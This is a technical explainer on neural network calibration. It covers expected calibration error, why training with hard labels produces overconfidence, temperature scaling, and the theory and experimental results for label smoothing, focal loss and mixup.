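# Label smoothing, focal loss and mixup: changes to training that reduce overconfidence in neural networks

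## Overconfidence, its measurement and the three remedies

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and assigns a probability to each possible class. Its answer is the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. Ideally, answers given with 80% confidence would be right 80% of the time. Networks trained in the usual way have often been overconfident, meaning that their confidence is higher than their accuracy. Label smoothing reduces this overconfidence by changing the training labels, focal loss by changing the loss (the quantity that training minimizes), and mixup by changing the training examples together with their labels.

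Overconfidence matters most when decisions depend on a network's confidence. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives two examples. A self-driving car should rely more on its other sensors when its image network cannot predict with confidence whether the road is clear, and a diagnostic system should pass a case to a doctor when its confidence is low. Both safeguards fail if the network's confidence is 95% whether or not its prediction is correct.

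### Calibration and how to measure it

A model is calibrated if, for every confidence level p, a fraction p of the answers it gives with that confidence are right. It is overconfident where its confidence is higher than its accuracy, and underconfident where its confidence is lower. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) cites a Wide ResNet, a type of image network, with an average confidence of 87% and an accuracy of 72% on CIFAR-100. This benchmark contains 60,000 small colour photographs in 100 classes.

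The usual summary of such gaps is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Confidence is a continuous number, so a test set hardly ever contains many answers with exactly 80% confidence. One therefore sorts the predictions into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

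Here n is the number of predictions and nₘ the number in group m. Suppose a model makes 100 predictions, which fall into three groups:

| Group | Predictions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 50 | 95% | 86% | 9 |
| Middle | 30 | 75% | 60% | 15 |
| Low | 20 | 55% | 60% | 5 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 9 + 0.3 × 15 + 0.2 × 5 = 10 percentage points. The model is underconfident in the lowest group, but that gap still adds to the total because the formula uses absolute values.

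If we merge the middle and low groups, the combined group has an average confidence of 67% and an accuracy of 60%, so its gap is 7 points and the ECE drops to 8. This happens without any change to the model, because part of the error in one group cancels the opposite error in the other.

Researchers group predictions differently. Guo and colleagues used 15 intervals of equal width. Most of a trained network's predictions fall into the top few intervals, which then dominate the result. Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, therefore also report a version with equally many predictions in each group. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, used 100 groups of equal size and warn that estimates of ECE can be strongly biased. A difference of about a point between two papers with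 different groupings may therefore mean very little, and comparisons within one paper are safer.

ECE also doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) reports an ECE of 9.4 points for ConvNeXt, a newer image network, on ImageNet, the standard benchmark with 1,000 classes. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time and was underconfident. A low ECE doesn't make a model useful, either. For example, a classifier that guesses among ten equally common classes, always with 10% confidence, has an ECE of about zero.

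### Why training produces overconfidence

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score for each class. These scores are the logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities. For class k with logit zₖ,

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Training compares the network's predicted probabilities with a label, usually a hard label, which puts probability 1 on the correct class and 0 on all others. The usual loss is cross-entropy, −Σₖ qₖ log pₖ, where qₖ is the label's probability for class k and pₖ is the network's. With a hard label, every term except the correct class's is zero, so the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class.

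Suppose a network gives three classes logits of 2, 1 and 0, and the first class is correct. That class gets a probability of 67%, and the loss is 0.41. Doubling the logits to 4, 2 and 0 raises the probability to 87% and lowers the loss to 0.14. Multiplying the original logits by five gives 99.3% and 0.007. The predicted class is correct in all three cases, but the loss keeps falling and would reach zero only with infinitely large logits. Overconfidence arises because, once a network classifies every training example correctly, training can still lower the loss by enlarging the weights, and with them the logits.

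The same enlargement can increase the loss on a new image. If the true class is the second one, the network is wrong, and its loss at the three scales rises from 1.41 to 2.14 to 5.01. Cross-entropy is a proper loss, so with unlimited data the true probabilities would minimize it, but real training sets are finite and a large network can fit them completely.

Guo and colleagues made the problem widely known. On CIFAR-100, they compared LeNet, a five-layer design from 1998, with a 110-layer ResNet, a much deeper and more accurate type of image network. The ECE was 4.85 points for LeNet and 16.53 for the ResNet. The gap was much smaller on CIFAR-10, a similar benchmark with ten classes, where the figures were 3.02 and 4.6. Most of their models, including some for text, had an ECE between 4 and 10 points. ECE rose as networks were made deeper or wider, and as weight decay, a penalty on large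 weights, was weakened, but they did not claim that these changes were the cause. Late in training, the test loss got worse while the test error still improved, from 29% to 27%, so the network was becoming more accurate while its probabilities got worse.

Mukhoti and colleagues studied this late phase by training a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 350 epochs, or passes through the training data, and tracking the loss separately for images the network classified correctly and incorrectly. After epoch 150, when they cut the learning rate (the size of the training steps) by a factor of ten, the average test loss began to rise. The rise came entirely from misclassified images, while the loss on correctly classified ones kept falling. ECE rose over the same period. The network was becoming more confident in both its wrong and right answers, much as in the three-class example. By epoch 300 it classified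 every training image correctly, yet over the next 50 epochs more training images moved into the highest confidence group.

Mukhoti and colleagues tried stopping training earlier, at the epoch with the lowest ECE on held-out data. This improved calibration but significantly increased test error.

In *On Mixup Training*, Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019) found that another network, trained on CIFAR-100, also kept growing more confident late in training after its accuracy had levelled off. They attributed this to hard labels, which allow no uncertainty about any example, so the network is in a sense trained to be overconfident.

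Network size cannot be the only cause of overconfidence, because models too small to memorise their training set can be overconfident too. Bai and colleagues proved this for logistic regression, a linear model with two classes, under conditions that should favour it: the data come from a logistic model, and there are many more examples (n) than parameters (d). The fitted model is still overconfident at every confidence level above 50%, by an amount roughly proportional to d/n. With a finite sample, the fitted weights point slightly away from the true ones, and the scores are too large given how closely they follow the true scores. More data reduces this overconfidence without eliminating it.

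The proof assumes normally distributed inputs and no penalty on the weights, and it does not directly cover deep networks. This kind of fitting commonly produces overconfidence, but not always. Bai and colleagues found the same overconfidence in a linear model trained on real images from five CIFAR-10 classes. They also constructed an artificial case in which the fitted model is underconfident, though only for confidences between 50% and 51%.

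Results from later image networks support this. In 2021 Minderer and colleagues found that the best models of the time were accurate and well calibrated, especially those that do not use convolutions (the sliding filters of older image networks). Within most families the larger models were somewhat worse calibrated, but size did not explain the differences between families. Hekler and colleagues then found underconfidence on ImageNet in all three of the newer models they tested, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT. These models differ from older networks in architecture, pretraining and regularisation (measures against overfitting), so the comparison does not show which difference is responsible. The overconfidence that Guo and colleagues described in 2017 was specific to the networks and training habits of that period, and anyone using a newer model should first check whether it is overconfident or underconfident.

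### Temperature scaling

There is also a way to repair confidence without touching the training. Post-hoc calibration corrects a finished model's probabilities with the help of held-out data, and its simplest form is temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a single positive number T before the softmax:

pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

A T above 1 lowers confidence and a T below 1 raises it, so the method can correct both overconfidence and underconfidence. Guo and colleagues choose the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy on the held-out data. Mukhoti and colleagues instead try values up to 10 in steps of 0.1 and keep the one with the lowest ECE.

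Dividing every logit by the same positive number doesn't change their order, so the predicted class and the accuracy stay the same. In the three-class example, dividing by T = 2 turns the logits 4, 2 and 0 back into 2, 1 and 0, and the confidence drops from 87% to 67%.

Temperature scaling works remarkably well for such a crude tool. It cut the ECE of Guo and colleagues' ResNet on CIFAR-100 from 16.53 points to 1.26. A more flexible method with thousands of parameters overfitted the held-out data and raised the same network's ECE to 25.49. For the underconfident ConvNeXt, Hekler and colleagues report that temperature scaling reduced the error from 9.4 points to 1.6. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) still calls it the simplest and most effective post-hoc method. Its simplicity is hard to dispute, but its claim to be the most effective is less certain, since Hekler and colleagues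 got consistently lower errors on ImageNet from two methods that fit a flexible curve.

Temperature scaling is limited because it uses the same T for every input. A T above 1 lowers confidence in right answers as well as wrong ones, and no single T can correct a model that is overconfident on some kinds of image and underconfident on others. Still, temperature scaling takes so little compute that any change to training has to be compared with it.

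### The three remedies

Label smoothing, focal loss and mixup all began as ways to make models more accurate. As *Deep Neural Network Calibration by Reducing Classifier Shift with Stochastic Masking* (2025) notes, researchers found only afterwards that they can improve calibration too.

**Label smoothing.** Szegedy and colleagues introduced this method in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015). It replaces the hard label with a soft label, which moves a small share ε of the probability from the correct class to all K classes equally:

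q′ₖ = (1 − ε) qₖ + ε / K

With the settings Szegedy and colleagues used, ε = 0.1 and 1,000 classes, the correct class keeps a probability of 0.9001 and every other class gets 0.0001. Some later papers, including that of Mukhoti and colleagues, divide ε among only the wrong classes, so the correct class keeps exactly 1 − ε, but the difference is negligible with many classes. Of the three remedies, label smoothing came closest to being designed to reduce confidence. Szegedy and colleagues had observed that hard labels keep pushing the largest logit further from the rest, and they wanted a less confident model to reduce overfitting. The benefit they reported was an error rate about 0.2 percentage points lower on ImageNet.

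**Focal loss.** This comes from object detection, the task of finding and naming the objects in a picture. A fast detector checks around 100,000 locations per image, nearly all of them empty background. Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, found that these easy cases swamped the training. Their remedy multiplies the cross-entropy by a factor that shrinks as p, the probability given to the correct class, grows:

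focal loss = −(1 − p)^γ log p

Focal loss gives much less weight to examples for which the network already assigns the correct class a high probability, p. With γ = 0 it is ordinary cross-entropy. Lin and colleagues got their best results with γ = 2, which makes the loss 100 times lower than cross-entropy when p = 0.9, but at most four times lower when p is 0.5 or less.

Suppose a detector has p = 0.9 at 100,000 background locations and p = 0.1 at 100 real objects. Under cross-entropy, the background contributes a total loss of about 10,500 and the objects about 230. Under focal loss with γ = 2, the totals are about 105 and 187, so the objects contribute more than the background. Lin and colleagues used this loss to train RetinaNet, which was as fast as earlier detectors of its type and more accurate than the slower designs that had previously been the most accurate. Their argument for the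 loss did not involve calibration. Mukhoti and colleagues proposed it for that purpose three years later.

**Mixup.** Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, designed the method against memorisation and against sensitivity to small, deliberate changes in the input. It trains the network on blends of two randomly chosen examples, blending their labels in the same proportion:

x̃ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ
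ỹ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are the inputs, yᵢ and yⱼ their hard labels, and λ a random number between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.7, mixup overlays a picture of a cat and one of a dog to make a single image, and gives it the label "0.7 cat, 0.3 dog".

The weight λ comes from a Beta(α, α) distribution, and α sets the strength of the mixing. When α is close to 0, nearly every blend is almost entirely one of the two originals, so training is close to ordinary. At α = 1 all proportions are equally likely, and at larger values most blends are near half and half. Zhang and colleagues used α = 1 on CIFAR-100, where mixup lowered the error of an 18-layer ResNet from 25.6% to 21.1%. On ImageNet, values between 0.1 and 0.4 helped, while large ones caused underfitting, where the network fits even its training data poorly. Thulasidasan and colleagues, who first examined how mixup affects calibration,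 found that when α was too high, the network became underconfident and its ECE rose again.

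## Theory: how each remedy lowers confidence

Label smoothing, focal loss and mixup each change which prediction gives the lowest training loss. The change is easy to calculate for an input with an uncertain label. Suppose there are two classes, and inputs identical to this one belong to class A 80% of the time. The correct confidence in class A is then 80%.

### Proper losses and the 80% example

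If a network gives class A a probability q, its expected cross-entropy on this input is

−0.8 log q − 0.2 log(1 − q)

with natural logarithms. The slope is zero where 0.8/q = 0.2/(1 − q), so the loss is lowest at q = 0.8. The same calculation works for any true probability, which is why cross-entropy is a proper loss. A loss is proper if predicting the true probabilities always gives the lowest expected loss, whatever those probabilities are. It is strictly proper if every other prediction does worse.

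*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), a study of language models, proves that for proper losses with any number of classes, a model whose loss is close to the lowest possible is also close to calibrated. But this holds only for the data on which the loss is low, and a network that has memorised its training set may have a low loss only on that set.

With two classes, A and B, label smoothing with ε = 0.1 replaces the label A with 95% A and 5% B, and the label B with the reverse. If 80% of the original labels for an input are A, the average smoothed label for A is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77. The loss is still cross-entropy, so it is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 77%.

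With focal loss and γ = 2, the expected loss is

−0.8 (1 − q)² log q − 0.2 q² log(1 − q)

and its slope is zero where

0.8 [(1 − q)²/q − 2(1 − q) log q] = 0.2 [q²/(1 − q) − 2q log(1 − q)]

The left side is how strongly the A labels push q up, and the right side is how strongly the B labels push it down. At q = 0.8 the left side is 0.11 and the right side is 1.16, so lowering q reduces the loss. The two sides are equal, at about 0.457, when q is 0.627, so the focal loss is lowest there. *Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness* (Komisarenko and Kull, 2024) uses the same example and gives about 0.62.

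Repeating the calculation for other true probabilities gives the following:

| True probability of class A | Cross-entropy lowest at | Label smoothing (ε = 0.1) lowest at | Focal loss (γ = 2) lowest at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 80% | 77% | 63% |
| 95% | 95% | 90.5% | 75% |
| 99% | 99% | 94.1% | 85% |
| 100% | 100% | 95% | 100% |

Label smoothing moves every prediction a tenth of the way towards 50%. Focal loss has a much larger effect than label smoothing on uncertain inputs, but none on certain ones. The certain inputs matter in practice because most training images occur only once, with a single hard label. For such an image, focal loss, like cross-entropy, keeps falling until the network is 100% confident.

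### Label smoothing

Label smoothing amounts to cross-entropy plus a pull towards equal probabilities. Inserting the smoothed label into the cross-entropy formula splits the loss into two parts:

(1 − ε) × (−log p) + ε × (−(1/K) Σₖ log pₖ)

The label smoothing loss has two parts. The first is ordinary cross-entropy with the hard label, −log p, where p is the predicted probability of the correct class. The second is cross-entropy with a uniform label, which is lowest when all K classes have equal predicted probability. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) uses this split to explain why smoothing counters overconfidence.

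*MaxSup* (2025) proves that label smoothing adds a penalty to the cross-entropy equal to ε times the difference between the correct class's logit and the average logit. With 10 classes and ε = 0.1, the smoothed label gives the correct class 0.91 and each wrong class 0.01. Suppose all wrong classes have the same logit, the correct class's logit is higher by d, and the model gives the correct class probability p. As d increases, the cross-entropy falls at a rate of 1 − p, which shrinks as p approaches 1, while the penalty rises at a constant rate of 0.09. The two rates balance at p = 0.91, where the correct class is 91 times as probable as each wrong one. The ideal gap is therefore ln 91, or about 4.5, whereas with a hard label it is infinite.

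According to *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025), label smoothing is equivalent to Bayesian updating that starts with a prior belief about the class probabilities and updates it with the labels. In the 10-class case, this prior has the same effect as adding a ninth of an extra observation to every training example, divided equally among the classes.

A smoothed label also treats all wrong classes alike, and this changes what the network represents internally. In *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019) projected the activations just before the last layer onto a plane, using examples from three classes at a time. After training with hard labels, each class formed a broad cluster. After label smoothing, the clusters were much tighter and sat at the corners of a regular triangle. One set of ImageNet classes included two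 similar ones, toy poodles and miniature poodles, and an unrelated fish, the tench. With hard labels, some poodles lay nearer to the tench cluster than others, and smoothing almost entirely removed these differences. The clusters were more spread out on the validation images than on the training images, which explains how a network trained with smoothing can still report a range of confidences.

The erased differences matter in distillation, where a small "student" network learns from the probabilities of a larger "teacher". The student learns which other classes an image resembles from the small probabilities the teacher gives to wrong classes. Müller and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. When the teacher was trained with hard labels, its error was 0.67% and the student's was 0.74%. Training the teacher with label smoothing lowered its error to 0.59% but raised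 the student's to 0.91%.

The first teacher also used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and the second did not, so the MNIST comparison doesn't isolate the effect of label smoothing. A second experiment, on CIFAR-10, supports the same conclusion. Students of teachers trained with label smoothing did no better than students trained directly on smoothed labels, and sometimes did worse.

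### Focal loss

There are two main explanations of why focal loss improves calibration. Mukhoti and colleagues start from the gradient, which determines how much each example changes the weights. For the last layer, they show that the gradient of focal loss is that of cross-entropy multiplied by

g(p, γ) = (1 − p)^γ − γ p (1 − p)^(γ−1) log p

where p is again the probability of the correct class. With γ = 3, g is about 1.29 at p = 0.1 and 0.004 at p = 0.9. An example the network gets badly wrong therefore has somewhat more influence than under cross-entropy, while one it already classifies with 90% confidence has about 260 times less. The factor falls below 1 at p ≈ 0.25. After that point the network has much less incentive to enlarge its weights.

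Mukhoti and colleagues' measurements on CIFAR-10 fit this explanation. The last layer's weights were at first larger with focal loss than with cross-entropy, but the order reversed between epochs 150 and 250, as the cross-entropy network was becoming miscalibrated. But when γ is about 7 or higher, the factor is already close to zero at p = 0.5, so learning stalls before the network becomes confident. Mukhoti and colleagues therefore also propose a version called FLSD-53, which uses γ = 5 for examples with p below 0.2 and γ = 3 for the rest.

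They also tested a logistic regression with two parameters, after flipping 10% of the labels. Cross-entropy and focal loss produced the same boundary between the classes, but the cross-entropy model made nearly all its errors with over 90% confidence. With 10% of the labels flipped, about 90% is the right confidence for a point well inside its class, so the experiment shows that focal loss lowers confidence, but not that it improves calibration.

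The second part of their explanation uses entropy, H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ, which is high when a prediction spreads its probability over many classes. Since (1 − p)^γ is at least 1 − γp whenever γ ≥ 1, they can show that

focal loss ≥ cross-entropy − γ H(p)

On this view, minimizing focal loss fits the labels while also rewarding spread-out predictions. But the inequality only gives a bound, and the bound and the loss can have their minima in different places. With a hard label, only the correct class's share of the entropy counts. For γ = 2, the bound is then lowest at p ≈ 0.73, while the focal loss is lowest at p = 1. Mukhoti and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that for hard labels the loss is minimized by predicting the label itself. The entropy bound therefore can't explain lower confidence on its own, and the small gradients near p = 1 must account for much of the effect.

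The case that focal loss lowers confidence is stronger when labels are uncertain. Shah, Cardone and Dytso (2026), in *Functional Properties of the Focal-Entropy*, prove that focal loss has a single best prediction, which ranks the classes in the true order and approaches equal probabilities as γ grows. This prediction is usually more spread out than the true probabilities, but with many classes, focal loss can push very small probabilities even lower. They prove that this cannot happen with two classes.

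Komisarenko and Kull explain the improvement differently. They prove that focal loss is equivalent to making the network's probabilities more confident with a fixed formula, then applying a proper loss to the result. In the 80% example, the network outputs 63% and the formula raises this to 80%, which minimizes the proper loss. The formula is applied only inside the loss, so the user sees 63%, and the network is underconfident on its training data.

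The formula closely resembles temperature scaling with T below 1. For two classes, Komisarenko and Kull find that the closest temperature satisfies 1/T ≈ 0.95γ + 0.85. At γ = 2, T is about 0.36, which raises a predicted probability of 63% to 81%. For three or more classes the match is looser, with errors of up to 8 percentage points at high γ.

Networks trained with cross-entropy typically need a temperature T of about 2 to 2.5 to correct their overconfidence on new data. For common values of γ, the focal formula corresponds to a T of about 0.4 to 0.5. Multiplying the two gives roughly 1, so the underconfidence on training data and the overconfidence that appears on new data approximately cancel, though an exact match isn't guaranteed. In CIFAR-10 experiments, the best temperature was 1.72 for cross-entropy, 0.77 for focal loss with γ = 3 and 0.44 with γ = 7, so strong focal loss left the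 networks underconfident on test images too.

The two explanations differ on whether focal loss narrows the gap between training and test data. According to Mukhoti and colleagues, focal loss keeps the weights small and so reduces overfitting, which should narrow the gap. Komisarenko and Kull assume that the gap is about as large as with cross-entropy, and that focal loss compensates by starting from a lower confidence.

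The shift in confidence from 80% to 63% occurs only when the network cannot tell apart inputs that have different labels. Once a network can memorise every image separately, the minimum of the loss no longer includes that shift, and only the small gradients hold confidence down. Both effects probably matter in real training, because a network treats similar images alike for a long time before it memorises them.

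Combining focal loss with soft labels requires caution because focal loss isn't strictly proper. *Beyond One-Hot Labels* (2025) points out that a network may not reproduce a soft label even at the minimum of the focal loss. For example, two-class label smoothing lowers a label from 100% to 95%, and focal loss with γ = 2 would lower the network's prediction further, to 75% (see the table above).

### Mixup

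Mixup looks quite unlike label smoothing, but contains a form of it. Carratino, Cissé and colleagues (2020), in *On Mixup Regularization*, take each blend and treat the example with the larger weight as the main one. Call this weight θ, which lies between 0.5 and 1, and its average θ̄. The partner is a random training example, so averaged over all partners it is simply the mean image x̄ with the mean label ȳ. Mixup is therefore equivalent to training on the shrunken pairs

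x̃ᵢ = x̄ + θ̄(xᵢ − x̄)
ỹᵢ = ȳ + θ̄(yᵢ − ȳ)

with added random noise whose average is zero.

If λ comes from Beta(1, 1), all values of θ between 0.5 and 1 are equally likely and θ̄ is 0.75. With balanced classes, the mean label gives each class 1/K, so the new label is 0.75 times the old one plus 0.25/K per class, which is label smoothing with a factor of 0.25. In the 80% example, this moves the target to 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.125 = 72.5%. A larger α brings both θ̄ and the smoothing factor closer to 0.5, which helps explain why Thulasidasan and colleagues found underconfidence when α was too high.

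Unlike label smoothing, mixup also adds noise to the image and label together, so an image that moves towards another class gets a label that moves towards that class. Carratino and colleagues show that this noise acts approximately as a penalty on networks whose outputs change in ways that do not match the labels.

Shrinking the images also matters, because a mixup network is trained on images pulled a quarter of the way towards the mean but is used on ordinary ones. Carratino and colleagues propose shrinking the test images too and dividing the resulting logits by θ̄. For balanced classes, the second step is temperature scaling with T = 0.75, which raises confidence and needs no held-out data. On ImageNet with α = 0.5, their correction reduced the ECE from 7.1 points to 2.8, but it made calibration worse on several sets of altered images.

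Whether lower confidence is an improvement depends on how overconfident the model would otherwise be. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *When and How Mixup Improves Calibration*, prove this for a simple model with two classes. Each class is a round, normally distributed cloud of points, with the two centres on opposite sides of the origin, and a linear classifier estimates the direction between them by averaging the training examples. Let p here be the number of parameters and n the number of examples. Their main results are:

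- If p/n lies between two positive constants, and both p and n are large, some setting of mixup gives a lower ECE than ordinary training, with high probability.
- If p/n is close enough to zero, every fixed setting of mixup gives a higher ECE.
- If the classes are far enough apart, the benefit of introducing a little mixup grows with p/n.

For example, suppose each centre is at distance 1 from the origin, the clouds have a standard deviation of 1, and p/n is 0.5. Random errors in the estimated direction make its squared length about 1.5 instead of 1, so the logits are 1.5 times too large. With λ from Beta(1, 1), mixup multiplies the estimate by about two thirds, which corrects the size of the logits. If p/n is near zero, the logits are already the right size without mixup, and the same reduction makes the classifier underconfident.

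Zhang, Deng and colleagues extend the result to some nonlinear transformations of such data and to test data that differ moderately from the training data. In their experiments with simple neural networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, mixup lowered the ECE of wide or deep networks and sometimes raised that of small ones, which agrees with the theory. But in the linear model, multiplying the estimate by two thirds is the same as temperature scaling with T = 1.5, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer mixup to a correction after training.

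### A case that temperature scaling cannot repair

Chidambaram and Ge (2023), in *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps*, found conditions under which changing the training has an advantage over temperature scaling. Suppose that there are 100 classes and that an image is equally likely to belong to class A or class B, so the correct prediction is 50% for each. A network that has memorised a very similar training image labelled A gives A a high logit and the other 99 classes, including B, roughly equal low ones. A low temperature puts nearly all the probability on A. Raising the temperature increases the probability of the 98 irrelevant classes about as much as that of B, moving all 100 classes towards 1%.

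Their first theorem generalizes this. It assumes that many classes overlap with a few others, that the network fits every training example with a clear margin, and that its logits change little close to those examples. Under these assumptions, the remaining error grows with the logarithm of the number of classes, even if one chooses the temperature using the true probabilities. With many classes, the result is no better than random guessing.

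The second theorem concerns a variant called d-Mixup, which blends d + 1 nearby examples at a time, where d is the number of input dimensions. Blends of A and B examples fill the region where the classes overlap, and their labels contain both classes. Under further conditions, including wide spacing between classes that do not overlap, the error stays below a constant however large the overlap is. A bound on the error is a weaker guarantee than good calibration, and d-Mixup would be impractical for images because it would have to blend thousands of them at once. Chidambaram and Ge conjecture that ordinary mixup of two images is enough for real networks.

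They tested ordinary mixup on image benchmarks after pairing up the classes and switching some of the training labels within each pair. On CIFAR-10 with half the labels switched, ordinary training with temperature scaling had a test cross-entropy of 5.95, compared with 1.77 for mixup without temperature scaling. Mixup's lower cross-entropy agrees with the theory, but the size of the difference is misleading. Giving all ten classes equal probability would have produced a cross-entropy of ln 10, or 2.30, and a very high temperature does almost the same. The temperature they used must therefore have been far from the best one for the test images, so much of the difference comes from a poorly fitted temperature, which the theorem does not cover.

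## Controlled experiments, before and after temperature scaling

All three methods lower confidence on real data, as the theory predicts. They usually improve calibration compared with ordinary training and no later correction. But label smoothing and mixup mostly give worse calibration than ordinary training followed by temperature scaling, and researchers disagree about how focal loss compares.

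### Raw outputs

Müller and colleagues tested label smoothing in three settings. On CIFAR-100, a 56-layer ResNet had an ECE of 15.0 points after ordinary training and 2.4 after smoothing with ε = 0.05. On ImageNet, smoothing with ε = 0.1 lowered the ECE of an Inception-v4 network from 7.1 to 3.5. In English-to-German translation, where they checked the network's confidence in each next word or word piece, smoothing lowered the ECE from 5.6 to 1.9.

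Smoothing also raised the translations' BLEU score, a standard measure of agreement with human translations. Better calibration explains only part of the improvement. When Müller and colleagues raised the temperature of the ordinary network, its ECE fell too, but its BLEU score rose only slightly and never reached that of the smoothed network.

Thulasidasan and colleagues tested mixup on several small image benchmarks, on ImageNet and on three text collections. ECE was lowest with α between about 0.2 and 0.4. Mixup generally did better than label smoothing, though not with a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet. The ECE of the mixup networks showed no upward trend, even after 1,000 epochs of training.

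Another experiment blended only the images, giving each blend the hard label of whichever image had the larger share. Most of the calibration benefit disappeared, which fits the finding that mixup contains a form of label smoothing.

The appendix to the same paper has less favourable results. An 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 was already fairly well calibrated after ordinary training, with an ECE of 2.3. Mixup with α = 0.4 lowered this to 1.9, but α = 1 raised it to 10, and label smoothing with ε = 0.1 raised it to 8.9. Thulasidasan and colleagues attribute the mixup result to underconfidence. Label smoothing also appears to have made the network underconfident. The smoothed network misclassified 4.5% of the test images, and since confidence cannot exceed 100%, overconfidence can add at most 4.5 points to the ECE. At least 4.4 points must therefore come from underconfidence.

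The main evidence for focal loss comes from Mukhoti and colleagues, who compared losses on 11 pairs of a data set and a network, nine with images and two with text. Their FLSD-53 version gave a lower ECE than cross-entropy on 10 of the 11 pairs, cutting it from 17.5 to 4.5 for a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. The exception was classifying film reviews as positive or negative, where ECE rose from 7.4 to 9.2 because the network became underconfident. Accuracy changed little, with a lower error rate than cross-entropy on six pairs and a higher one on five.

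### Temperature scaling as the baseline

Unlike these comparisons, the next table also shows the ordinary network corrected after training. The first three rows come from Müller and colleagues and the others from Mukhoti and colleagues. A dash means they gave no figure. Tiny-ImageNet is a smaller, 200-class version of ImageNet.

| Data and network | Remedy | Ordinary training | Ordinary, scaled | Remedy | Remedy, scaled |
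|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-56 | Label smoothing | 15.0 | 2.1 | 2.4 | – |
| ImageNet, Inception-v4 | Label smoothing | 7.1 | 2.2 | 3.5 | – |
| Translation, Transformer | Label smoothing | 5.6 | 1.8 | 1.9 | – |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | Label smoothing | 17.5 | 3.4 | 7.8 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | Focal loss | 17.5 | 3.4 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Label smoothing | 15.3 | 5.5 | 15.2 | 6.5 |
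| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Focal loss | 15.3 | 5.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

Temperature scaling gave a lower ECE than label smoothing in all three of Müller and colleagues' settings, although two of the margins were only 0.1 and 0.3 points. In Mukhoti and colleagues' experiments, cross-entropy with temperature scaling still had a lower ECE when the label-smoothed network was scaled too, on all 11 pairs of dataset and network.

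On Tiny-ImageNet, label smoothing turned an overconfident network into an equally underconfident one. The raw ECE was almost the same without smoothing (15.3) and with it (15.2), but the best temperature was 1.4 for the ordinary network and 0.7 for the smoothed one.

Focal loss did much better, with FLSD-53 beating cross-entropy on all 11 pairs after scaling. On CIFAR-10, three of the four margins are under 0.1 points and mean little. On CIFAR-100 the margins range from 0.3 to 3.0 points, and on Tiny-ImageNet the margin is 3.7 points. But unscaled focal loss beat scaled cross-entropy on only 3 of the 11 pairs, so these results support using focal loss with temperature scaling rather than instead of it.

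### Calibrated and calibratable

Wang, Feng and Zhang (2021), in *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks*, found that ordinary training was usually best once they allowed a correction afterwards. They trained a 32-layer ResNet on three image benchmarks, including SVHN (photographs of house numbers), and a smaller network on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of messages on 20 topics. These are their average ECEs over five runs:

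| Data | Ordinary | Label smoothing | Focal loss | Ordinary, scaled | Label smoothing, scaled | Focal loss, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 3.03 | 1.84 | 1.01 | 0.72 | 1.35 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | 6.43 | 2.72 | 3.00 | 0.95 | 2.54 | 1.39 |
| CIFAR-100 | 19.53 | 2.27 | 2.34 | 1.35 | 1.37 | 2.14 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 20.82 | 5.85 | 3.82 | 3.11 | 5.22 | 3.77 |

Ordinary training is the worst calibrated in every row before scaling and the best calibrated in every row after it, though label smoothing practically ties with it on CIFAR-100 after scaling. Wang, Feng and Zhang conclude that the remedies make networks better calibrated but less calibratable, meaning that more error remains after post-hoc calibration.

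They argue that the remedies erase the difference between easy and hard examples. They measured how hard a training image was by the epoch from which the network classified it correctly for the rest of training. After ordinary training, the largest logits covered a wide range and still separated images learned early from images learned late. Label smoothing squeezed the logits into a narrow range where the two groups overlapped. Focal loss also compressed them, but less. If an easy and a hard image have the same logits, no temperature can give them different confidences.

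Wang, Feng and Zhang also followed label smoothing through training, choosing the best possible temperature at each epoch. The ECE that remained after scaling began to rise partway through training, and it rose earlier and further with stronger smoothing. Because networks tend to learn easy examples first, they conjecture that smoothing holds down confidence in the easy examples while the network is still fitting the hard ones, until the two are difficult to tell apart.

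This is plausible, but losing information does not by itself raise ECE. Suppose half the images are easy and half are hard, and a network classifies 95% of the easy ones and 65% of the hard ones correctly. If it gives every answer 80% confidence, its confidence no longer distinguishes easy images from hard ones, but its ECE is zero because its overall accuracy is also 80%.

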